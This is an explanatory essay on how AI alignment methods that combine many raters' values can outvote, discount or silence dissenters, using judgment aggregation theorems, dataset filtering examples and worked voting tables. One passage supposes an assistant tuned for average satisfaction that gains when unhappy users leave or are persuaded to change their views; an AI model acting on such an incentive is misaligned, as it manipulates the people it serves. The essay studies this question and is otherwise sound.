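# Whether AI systems that combine many people's values are pushed to suppress dissenters

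## What it means to combine many people's values, and what would count as suppression

Language-model assistants and many other AI systems learn how to behave from the judgments of large numbers of people who disagree, yet each system ends up with one pattern of behaviour. Pluralistic alignment is work on making AI systems represent or serve people whose values differ. Much of its theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how individual votes, preferences or judgments combine into collective ones. A recurring worry is that the need for consistency, the training procedure or the system's own incentives might push the system to give dissenters less than their share of influence.

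*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant what concepts to put into a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One reply apologises and refuses, while another calls the question fascinating and starts designing. Human raters disagreed about which was better. The example comes from MultiPref, a dataset with four raters for each pair of replies. Suppose three of them want the assistant to engage and one wants it to refuse. The assistant can't satisfy all four, because it can't both help and refuse the next user who asks.

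Disagreement among raters is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of those in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Most of these disagreements are fairly mundane and concern length, formatting, or what a vague prompt meant. Only about 5% of the diverging examples involve a straight choice between complying and refusing.

Each of the four raters is a value source, meaning a person, group or document whose judgments or preferences the designers want the system to take into account. The rater who wants a refusal is a dissenting source, because that rater's input conflicts with most of the others on this question. A vote to engage counts as +1 and a vote to refuse counts as −1. The full list of inputs, here (+1, +1, +1, −1), is a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one collective judgment, ranking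 or policy. Majority rule adds up the votes and follows the sign of the total. Here the total is +2, so the assistant engages. A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a weight before adding. If the dissenter has a weight of 4 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the total is −1, so the assistant refuses.

Four raters choosing between two options can produce sixteen voting profiles, and a rule for combining their votes can assign "engage", "refuse" or a tie to each. By the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, that makes 3 to the power of 16, or about 43 million, possible rules, and the votes don't determine which one to use. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that choosing a rule is itself a moral decision, as is choosing whose views count and how to measure them. In their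 view, developers who leave ethics to a vote only move the ethical question to a less visible place.

The inputs can also differ in whether they are judgments or preferences. A judgment accepts or rejects a proposition that is true or false, such as "this reply would help someone plan violence". A preference ranks one option above another. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theory of collective judgment as a generalisation of social choice from preferences to judgments of every sort. Its central question, according to List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation*, is how a group can reach consistent judgments on a set of propositions from its members' individual judgments. In practice, a rater's click doesn't show whether it expresses a judgment or a preference. Someone who picks the refusal may find the subject distasteful, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that a helpful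 answer would be dangerous.

### How human feedback becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard method for turning such clicks into behaviour. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) called it the primary strategy of the leading AI companies at the time. The method has three steps.

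In the first step, a rater sees a prompt and two candidate replies and marks the better one. The developers collect many thousands of these marks.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a single score that predicts the marks. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

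P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A gap of about 1.1 gives 75%, which matches three raters in four. The formula does not include who made the comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one common truth. If raters really do disagree, fitting the scores amounts to running an election, and under idealised conditions it picks the same winner as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

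Finally, the developers tune the assistant to score well. Its policy is the probability with which it gives each possible response. Tuning raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The raters take no part in this stage, so the person who wanted a refusal influences the assistant only through their vote's effect on the scores.

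In constitution-based training, people supply a list of written principles instead of most of the comparisons. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model critiques and revises its own replies using a principle from the list, and a model given the principles then judges which of two replies is better. Those judgments train the reward model. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes developers' growing reliance on model-generated data in place of data that people curate. Disagreements still have to be settled, but now they are about the principles, because somebody has to decide which ones go on the list and what happens when two of them clash.

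An attempt to involve the public can easily leave out disagreement. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank replies to contentious prompts, and used the answers to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, though it acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

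### Outvoted, discounted, silenced

A group can lose without being suppressed, so identifying suppression requires a measure. The natural one compares a group's influence with its share of the population. A group that makes up a quarter of the people concerned has proportionate influence if its inputs carry a quarter of the weight in the calculation that determines the system's behaviour. Social choice theorists have a related requirement called anonymity: the result must stay the same if people swap votes.

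A stricter test, for systems that can vary their replies, compares a view's share of the population with its share of the outputs. If a quarter of people favour refusal and the assistant refuses one time in a hundred, their view has almost disappeared from its behaviour, even if the votes were counted fairly. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. But the stricter test may not always be right, since few people would want an assistant to help with a dangerous request one time in four because a quarter of raters approved.

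Under majority rule, the lone rater in the video-game case is outvoted, meaning that their vote counts as much as anyone else's but is on the losing side. That rater may win on the next prompt. A group that loses on every prompt is still only outvoted in this sense, though that may not reassure its members.

A source is discounted when it counts for less than its share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends excluding or down-weighting responses that appear to have no real preference behind them, for instance when the same rater gives very different ratings to a routine greeting. If the dissenter in the video-game case were such a rater, giving them half a vote would be a discount.

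A formula for combining people's values can give large groups less than proportional weight, rather than discounting minorities. In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released a dataset of criteria that members of the public had written and rated, with a formula for scoring replies against them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula, which multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with sixteen raters carries only twice the weight of an equally well-rated criterion that one participant wrote and nobody else saw.

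A source is silenced when its input is removed or altered, or when it leaves altogether. Removal is routine in preparing training data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings for each pair of replies, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other and averaged those. Suppose five people give ratings of −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The average of all five is zero, a tie. The filter keeps only −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset records that the first reply is better. When even the three closest ratings lay more than two points apart, Wang and colleagues dropped the whole example, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important.

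*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, went further and threw out the annotations of raters who "consistently had low agreement with others". Filtering of all kinds excluded about half of the data collected. Much of the excluded work was presumably careless, and *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that some differences between raters come from individual preference. But measuring agreement with others cannot distinguish careless raters from those whose preferences are merely unusual.

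Filtering also makes raters seem to agree more than they did. When Zhang and colleagues put the excluded HelpSteer2 annotations back, agreement between raters was 0.389 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered companion dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. The comparison is rough, since one number comes from separate ratings of each reply and the other from direct comparisons, but filtering very likely explains a good part of the gap. Outsiders can check this only if the individual ratings are public. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which treats variation among raters as worth keeping, notes that HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores and that a later update added the individual annotations.

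### Where a push against dissent could come from

Some of the pressure is logical. If the collective view has to be consistent, somebody's input may have to be overridden, and impossibility theorems show that for some sets of connected questions no reasonable rule avoids this. The dataset from Hitzig and colleagues contains a practical example of conflicting input. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria with positive average ratings include both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. It is hard to see how one reply could do both. The researchers also made a "core" version of the dataset, which keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and for this prompt it includes neither of the two. They say the core version often reflects the biases of dominant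 perspectives among participants.

By one measure, that pruning did not make the criteria worse. The core criteria matched the crowd's overall ranking of replies on 76% of comparisons, and the full set on 75%. But the overall ranking is itself an average, so agreement with it would hardly fall if pruning removed something that only a few people cared about.

Pressure from training arises when the procedure reduces a minority's influence even though consistency doesn't require it. In the video-game case, the Bradley–Terry formula can represent a three-to-one split as a score gap of about 1.1. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take the majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. The reward model is then trained on a win for engaging, just as it would be if the vote had been unanimous.

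A separate question is whether a system has an incentive to remove dissent, meaning that it does better by its own objective if dissent disappears. Suppose a company tunes an assistant to maximise the average satisfaction of its active users. The average rises whenever a dissatisfied user leaves or the assistant persuades one to change their mind, even if nobody intends this. Whether real systems respond to such an incentive is an empirical question. Keeping everyone's votes equal would not remove it, because the system could still gain by changing who is left to vote and what they think.

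### Mistakes and differences in values

Giving a dissenter less weight is sometimes right. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If a question has a correct answer, and each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then the majority is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With three people who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time; with eleven, it is right about 92% of the time. When these assumptions hold, a lone dissenter on a factual question is probably wrong. But if each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. And if everyone took their view from the same source, a hundred votes are no more reliable than one.

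In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) shows why the argument does not apply to every dispute. Suppose Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. If the system has conclusive evidence that it is closed, it should give Alice's belief no weight. Now suppose Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither preference can be factually wrong, so Dan's being outnumbered would not be evidence of an error. The situation calls for a fair compromise, and discounting Dan's preference would simply give him less.

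Moral disagreement is harder to classify. Robinson's example is a couple who argue over whether they are obliged to give their holiday money to charity. Both would like the holiday, but only if taking it is permissible, so their dispute is not about what they want. If there are moral truths, as Robinson assumes, the number of people on each side might be evidence about them, and a moral dissenter might be mistaken much as Alice is. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths will think the couple's dispute is like Carla and Dan's. So whether it can ever be right to discount a moral minority for being wrong depends partly on whether moral truths exist, which philosophers have not settled.

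Training data seldom shows which kind of disagreement is present. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health messages after a shared calibration session. Agreement was poor on all eight factors, and suicide and self-harm were among the topics with the widest disagreement. On whether replies were clear enough about the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 out of 5, while another spread the same replies over 3, 4 and 5. From the scores alone, the first psychiatrist might seem to have been clicking the same button without thinking. But in an interview, this psychiatrist explained that only replies that told the user outright that they came from an AI and not a professional got high marks. A study with three raters can't establish how often a deliberate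 standard looks like careless rating, but it shows that this can happen among experts on a matter of safety.

Checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated later or reworded is a better test than checking whether they agree with others. Ghafouri and colleagues favour tests of this sort, which would not penalise dissenters who answer consistently. Filtering raters this way can still change the outcome, though. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so removing those raters shifts the result as well as reducing noise. Consistent raters can also disagree for reasons other than their values. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they can disagree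 on every reply, and the remedy is to write a clearer question.

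## Why consistent collective judgments must sometimes override people

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members do. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager) describes how this happens in courts with several judges, and *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) illustrates it with a negligence case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care.

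| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three judges accept that a defendant is liable if and only if he caused the harm and had a duty of care. Judge A thinks he caused the harm but had no duty, so A finds him not liable. Judge B thinks he had a duty but didn't cause the harm, so B also finds him not liable. Judge C thinks both conditions hold and finds him liable. Each judge's reasoning is consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it finds that the defendant caused the harm, had a duty of care, and is not liable, which contradicts the law. This happens because each condition has the support of two judges, but only C accepts both.

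Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that bases its decisions on shared reasons. Suppose an AI assistant should refuse a request only if the request is dangerous and a helpful reply would add to the danger. If a developer asks raters whether each condition is met and whether the assistant should refuse, their answers could follow the same pattern as the judges'.

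To be consistent, the court has to go against at least one of its own majorities. It has four consistent verdicts to choose from:

| Consistent verdict | Majority it overrides | Individual votes it goes against, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Caused, duty, liable | A and B on liability | 4 |
| Caused, no duty, not liable | B and C on duty | 4 |
| Not caused, duty, not liable | A and C on causation | 4 |
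| Not caused, no duty, not liable | A and C on causation, B and C on duty | 5 |

The inconsistent majority verdict goes against only three votes, so any consistent verdict must go against at least four. If the court finds the defendant liable, its verdict matches Judge C's votes on every question, even though C is the only judge who voted for liability.

A group that follows the majority view on each reason can even override everyone. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different condition is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two out of three vote that each condition is met, and if the group follows those votes, it adopts a sacrifice that nobody supports.

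### The theorem of List and Pettit

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that rules other than majority voting can also produce inconsistent collective judgments if they share a few of its features.

They consider a group of n people, with n at least 2, who judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" (written P ∧ Q) and its negation, ¬(P ∧ Q). Person i accepts a set of these propositions, Φᵢ. Each person's set has to be complete (for every proposition, it contains either the proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (it contains whatever follows from it, among the propositions under discussion). An aggregation rule F turns the profile (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) into a collective set Φ, which has to meet the same three requirements. List and Pettit add three conditions on the rule itself:

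- Universal domain: F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) exists for every profile in which each Φᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the people.
- Systematicity: there is one function f such that, for every profile and every proposition φ, the group accepts φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1. Here δᵢ(φ) is 1 if person i accepts φ and 0 if not. The same pattern of votes gets the same result whatever the proposition is.

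No rule satisfies all of these. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many people support it, not on who they are or which proposition it is. In the judges' case, let P be "caused the harm" and Q be "had a duty". Then P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, then because it has rejected ¬(P ∧ Q), completeness forces it to accept P ∧ Q, which implies P, a proposition it has rejected.

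Larger odd groups can be formed by adding pairs of people, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even group, half the members can accept P ∧ Q and half reject it. The proposition and its negation then have the same support, so the group has to accept both or neither.

This argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so the theorem also covers rules that require two thirds or unanimity, and even rules that follow the minority. List and Pettit regard systematicity as their most controversial condition, since it stops a rule from treating reasons differently from conclusions, or "liable" differently from "not liable".

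### Questions with many possible answers

People who evaluate AI systems often give scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the result to questions with any number of possible answers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

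| | Productivity (EUR per worker) | Workers | GDP (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's productivity and workforce estimates multiply to give that expert's GDP estimate, but the group's medians and averages don't. The median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The average productivity and workforce imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. If the panel keeps the median productivity and workforce and multiplies them, it gets exactly Expert 3's answers, including a GDP figure that both other experts consider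 too low. If it keeps the median productivity and median GDP, the workforce has to be about 27.4 million, which no expert estimated.

Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 shows that no rule can satisfy six conditions at once. Three of them are familiar: the rule must work for every profile of consistent answers (universality), return consistent answers (collective rationality) and treat people alike (anonymity). The other three are:

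- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the group splits into two camps, each backing one complete set of answers. If a camp wins, it would also have won if the two camps had swapped answers.
- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question. In symbols, J(x) depends only on J₁(x), …, Jₙ(x), where Jᵢ(x) is person i's answer to question x.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if someone changes their answers to match the group's, the group's answers don't change.

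The theorem applies whenever some set of answers to three or more questions is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one answer is dropped. The three medians in the table are one such set. Dietrich and List call problems of this kind non-simple. The theorem still applies when people disagree about how the questions are connected, because the model can include the choice of formula as one more question.

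Of these conditions, the median rule violates only collective rationality. Averaging also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises above 15.

### When one source decides everything

The theorems so far assume anonymity, which rules out dictators. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) drops this assumption and replaces systematicity with independence. The group still decides each proposition only from the votes on it, but may use different rules for different propositions. The paper also requires unanimity preservation, meaning that the group accepts any proposition everyone accepts. When the propositions are connected tightly enough, the only such rules that always give complete and consistent results are dictatorships, in which the group always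 adopts one fixed person's judgments, whatever the others' judgments are.

The judges' case helps explain why. When questions are tightly connected, any group that can win on one can win on all of them. Suppose A and C together can win on causation, and B and C together can win on duty. If both pairs win, the court must find the defendant liable, even though only C accepts that conclusion. So C alone can win on liability, and therefore on everything. In general, whenever two groups can each win, the people who belong to both can win too. Repeating this step leaves a single person who can win on every question.

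Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, identified exactly which sets of yes-or-no questions force dictatorship. Such a set must meet two conditions. First, a chain of deductions must lead from any answer on any question to any answer on any other, where each step may take some further answers as given. Second, the constraints must not be purely about whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If they are, the group can avoid dictatorship by answering yes whenever an odd number of people do, provided it has an odd number of members. With three people, this rule gives every split decision to the outnumbered person. Dokow and Holzman call it unattractive, which seems fair.

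The court's three questions do not force dictatorship, because no chain of deductions leads from a "no" to a "yes". The court can adopt the rule of answering yes to a question only when every judge does. In the judges' case, this rule gives a no to all three questions, which is consistent. The rule treats the judges equally and handles each question separately, but it breaks systematicity, since one vote is enough for "not liable" while "liable" needs all three. It also gives a lone dissenter who votes no a great deal of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* is therefore mistaken when it lists the court's questions among those that leave only dictatorships.

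This way out fails if the court must also decide whether at least one of the two conditions holds. All three judges say yes, so the court must too, but under the rule it answers no to each condition separately. Dokow and Holzman prove that with these four questions, dictatorship is the only rule left.

Preferences can be treated the same way, by counting "A is better than B" as a proposition. Suppose three raters rank three replies: plain help, help with a warning, and a refusal. The first rater ranks them in that order. The second prefers the warning, then the refusal, then plain help. The third prefers the refusal, then plain help, then the warning. Two raters prefer plain help to the warning, two prefer the warning to the refusal, and two prefer the refusal to plain help. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Any ranking the group adopts must go against at least one of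 these majorities.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from around 1950, generalises the problem. With three or more alternatives, a rule must be a dictatorship if it always produces a proper ranking, respects unanimity and ranks each pair of alternatives using only people's rankings of that pair. Dietrich and List derive the theorem, for rankings without ties, from their result about judgments, and Dokow and Holzman derive it from theirs.

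### Ways out

Groups make consistent decisions by giving up one of the conditions. The effect on dissenters depends on which one they give up.

One option is to give up universal domain and handle only certain profiles. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the problem disappears if people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments match that person's and are consistent. People at the ends of the line may lose often, but their votes count equally. The three judges can't be lined up this way. C, the only yes on liability, would have to stand at one end, and whoever stood in the middle would then say no to a condition that the other two accept.

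A developer can't choose what a population thinks. List and Pettit mention discussion as a way to align people's views, though they are unsure it works. A developer could also exclude the people whose views prevent this alignment, but that would silence them.

Alternatively, the group can give up completeness and leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that a group considering k propositions, not counting negations separately, never contradicts itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any given accepted proposition. Since the group accepts at most k propositions, at least one member accepts them all. That member's judgments are consistent, so the group's are too.

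The required majorities are high, more than two thirds for three propositions and more than 90% for ten. The group may also be unable to accept what follows from its own judgments. Suppose that out of 100 people, 34 accept both P and Q, 33 accept only P and 33 accept only Q. P and Q each have 67 supporters, which is just enough. If the group then accepts P ∧ Q because it follows from P and Q, it overrides the 66 people who don't accept both.

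Requiring the group to accept what follows from its judgments brings back a milder form of dictatorship. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, show that when abstention is possible, the same connections that led to dictatorship lead to oligarchy. A fixed set of people decides whatever its members agree on, and each of them can block a judgment. Every dissenter has a veto if the oligarchy includes everyone, but if it includes only a few people, nobody else has any influence. Even a veto only lets people block judgments they reject, not secure the ones they want. An AI assistant also can't stay neutral by leaving a question open, because if its raters can't settle whether a request is dangerous, it still has to help or refuse, and either choice overrides some of them.

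Giving up question-by-question aggregation is usually the most practical option. The group can then consider all the answers together, for example by voting on the reasons and deducing the conclusion. It can also choose the consistent set of answers with the smallest total distance from everyone's individual answers. According to Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, such distance-based rules can satisfy all six of its conditions except issuewise independence. For the judges, if distance is the number of differing answers, three of the four verdicts tie at a total distance of four, so the court needs a tie-breaker. People's answers to one question can also affect the result on another, which gives them opportunities to vote strategically. But consistency doesn't require anyone's input to count for less than anyone else's.

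Reward models also take this approach. Their scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. The method that Halpern and colleagues compare to a Borda count avoids cycles by letting comparisons with other responses affect how two responses rank against each other.

Finally, the group can give up anonymity, which discounts people more directly than any of the other options. List and Pettit suggest that the group could appoint someone to decide, perhaps only when a contradiction appears. A developer who decides which of two conflicting principles an assistant should follow plays much the same role.

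### How often inconsistency arises

An impossibility theorem shows only that some combination of individual judgments causes a problem. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely such a combination is. In List's model, each person independently accepts both of two conditions, P and Q, only P, only Q, or neither, and the probabilities of these four options are the same for everyone. The group then votes by majority on P, Q and the conclusion.

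| Chance of accepting both / only P / only Q / neither | Inconsistency with 3 people | With 51 people | With 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 31% | 61% |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Three people with four possible views each can produce 64 profiles. Six of these, or about 9%, lead to inconsistent collective judgments. They are the six ways of assigning the three judges' views to three people.

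In large groups, small differences in opinion can determine whether collective judgments are consistent. If P and Q each have more than 50% expected support but fewer than 50% of people are expected to accept both, the probability of inconsistency approaches 1 as the group grows. If expected support for either P or Q is below 50%, or more than 50% of people are expected to accept both, it approaches 0. So for a system that consults thousands of people, inconsistency depends mostly on how opinion is distributed rather than on chance.

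Groups of moderately reliable people are especially prone to inconsistent majority judgments. Suppose P and Q are both true and each person is right about each 60% of the time, independently. In a large group, about 60% accept P and 60% accept Q, but only 36% accept both, so the majority almost certainly accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q". With two conditions, this inconsistency disappears in large groups only if people are right more than about 71% of the time, since 0.71 squared is about one half. With four conditions, even 80% isn't enough, because 0.8 to the fourth power is about 41%.

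Another result in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper is that the probability of inconsistency under the median rule falls to zero as the group grows, if people are competent on every question. But people who are right about each condition 60% of the time reach the correct conclusion only 36% of the time, and Dietrich and List regard their assumptions as very unrealistic.

List concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions, and the 2001 version of the paper suggested that it is more likely than a Condorcet cycle. But the calculations are for random, independent opinions, and real opinions often cluster. The more closely people's views line up along a single spectrum, the rarer contradictions become.

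### From the theorems to minorities

When the majority judgments on different questions fit together, the minority on each question loses because it is outvoted, not because of any consistency requirement. Requiring consistency changes the result only when majority judgments contradict each other, and then at least one of those majorities must be overridden.

Individual dissenters can still suffer from this. If the court decides that the defendant caused the harm but had no duty of care, Judge C, who was already outvoted on liability, also loses on duty, even though B agrees with C about it. A procedure that always resolved contradictions this way would keep hurting people like C. That would result from the choice of procedure, because nothing in the theorems makes this verdict better than the one that agrees with C on every question.

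A group doesn't always need consistent reasons. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both want the better food, but Patricia thinks the bistro has it and Lisa thinks the rib place does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but only cares about convenience, and the bistro is closer. The bistro wins by two votes to one. If they voted on reasons instead, a majority would choose by quality and a majority would rate the rib place's food higher, so they would go there. Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to deny Jane her vote for that reason. When a group is combining preferences, it can often just count what people want. An assistant that only has to choose between two replies might be in this position, but one that also explains its refusals needs reasons that fit its conclusions.

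Alignment papers sometimes draw more from Arrow's theorem than it supports. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites the theorem to argue that combining preferences always involves value choices, while acknowledging that its formal conditions don't transfer directly to training on human feedback. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for that argument, since somebody has to decide which condition to give up. But the paper then claims that under majority voting or averaging "minority viewpoints are suppressed", with an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct replies and 40% prefer careful caveats.

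Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to that example because it requires at least three alternatives. With only two, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. The 40% lose because the model gives everyone the same kind of reply and more people prefer the other kind. Gârbacea may well be right that this serves them badly, and letting the model adapt to each user could help.

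## How the choice of procedure decides who is overridden

When majority judgments contradict each other, the procedure for combining the votes determines which majority is overridden. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether an assistant should refuse a certain request. Everyone agrees that it should refuse if and only if the answer would contain dangerous information and that information is hard to find elsewhere.

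| | Dangerous? | Hard to find? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 people | Yes | No | No |
| 30 people | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (70) | Yes (70) | No (60) |

A premise-based procedure puts each condition for refusing to a vote and derives the conclusion from the results. Each condition passes by 70 to 30, so the assistant refuses, although 60 people wanted it to answer. A conclusion-based procedure puts only the final question to a vote, so the group takes no position on the conditions. The assistant then answers, by 60 to 40. Both procedures count everyone equally, but the 40 people who want a refusal get it only under the premise-based one.

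The group could also vote on the questions one at a time, with earlier answers constraining later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such procedures sequential priority rules. If refusal comes last, the group has already accepted both conditions and must refuse. In the other four of the six orders, the group votes against refusing before it has voted on both conditions, so it must reject whichever condition comes last, even though 70 people accept it. Someone who knew the votes in advance could choose the result by setting the order.

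Minimum total disagreement, the distance-based rule from the three-judge case, picks the consistent set of answers with the fewest differences from people's own answers.

| Collective answers | Differences from the 40 | From the first 30 | From the second 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, hard to find, refuse | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Dangerous, easy to find, answer | 80 | 0 | 60 | 140 |
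| Harmless, hard to find, answer | 80 | 60 | 0 | 140 |
| Harmless, easy to find, answer | 120 | 30 | 30 | 180 |

Refusal wins because the majority against it is the smallest of the three, and this rule overrides the smallest majority. If ten of the 40 people who favour refusal moved, five to each of the other camps, the majority against refusal would be 70 and the other two would be 65. This rule would then have the assistant answer. The premise-based procedure would still have it refuse, even though only 30 people would favour refusing.

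Counting differences this way may exaggerate some of them. Two people who both think the information is dangerous, but disagree about how hard it is to find, must also disagree about refusing, so one difference counts twice. Duddy and Piggins raised this objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to turn one person's answers into another's. On that measure, refusal wins here by 60 to 100. The measure also breaks the three-way tie among the judges, in favour of finding the defendant liable.

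Some procedures try to spread dissatisfaction evenly instead of minimising the total. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, two friends want to buy an acquaintance a book and take her out to dinner, while a third wants to do neither. Minimising total disagreement means doing both, which overrules the third friend on both. Doing only one is more equal, because each friend gets their way on one item and loses on the other. This gives a lone dissenter more than a majority vote would. Spreading dissatisfaction evenly helps less with the 100 people, because every consistent set of answers leaves at least 40 of them disagreeing on two or more questions.

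The premise-based procedure favours refusal here only because the policy joins the conditions with "and". Pettit describes three judges deciding whether to order a retrial, which the law requires if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three want a retrial, but each ground has only one supporter, so a premise-based vote denies the retrial. Similarly, a premise-based vote on a policy of refusing requests that are either illegal or harmful could lead an assistant to help with requests that most people want it to refuse.

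In Pettit's safety example, the premise-based procedure commits the workers to a pay sacrifice that all three reject. This can happen even when almost everyone accepts each condition. With ten workers and ten conditions, each condition could have the support of nine workers while all ten opposed the sacrifice. Minimum total disagreement avoids this result in the three-worker case, because accepting the sacrifice goes against six individual answers, while adopting any one worker's answers goes against only four. The group then rejects the sacrifice but has to override two workers about one of the conditions.

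### Opportunities for strategic voting

People who expect a procedure to override them may gain by misreporting their views. In the negligence case, Judge A thinks the defendant caused the harm but had no duty of care. Under the premise-based procedure, the court finds the defendant liable. If A falsely votes no on causation, the court rejects causation by two votes to one and finds the defendant not liable, which A believes is the right verdict.

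Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's answer to a question can sometimes move it towards their own by misreporting their judgments. Their Theorem 2 shows that if a rule accepts every profile and is never manipulable, it must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Roughly, if answers to one question can affect the result on another, someone will sometimes gain by lying about the first. If the group's answer can change because someone switches to agree with it, a dissenter will sometimes gain by pretending to agree.

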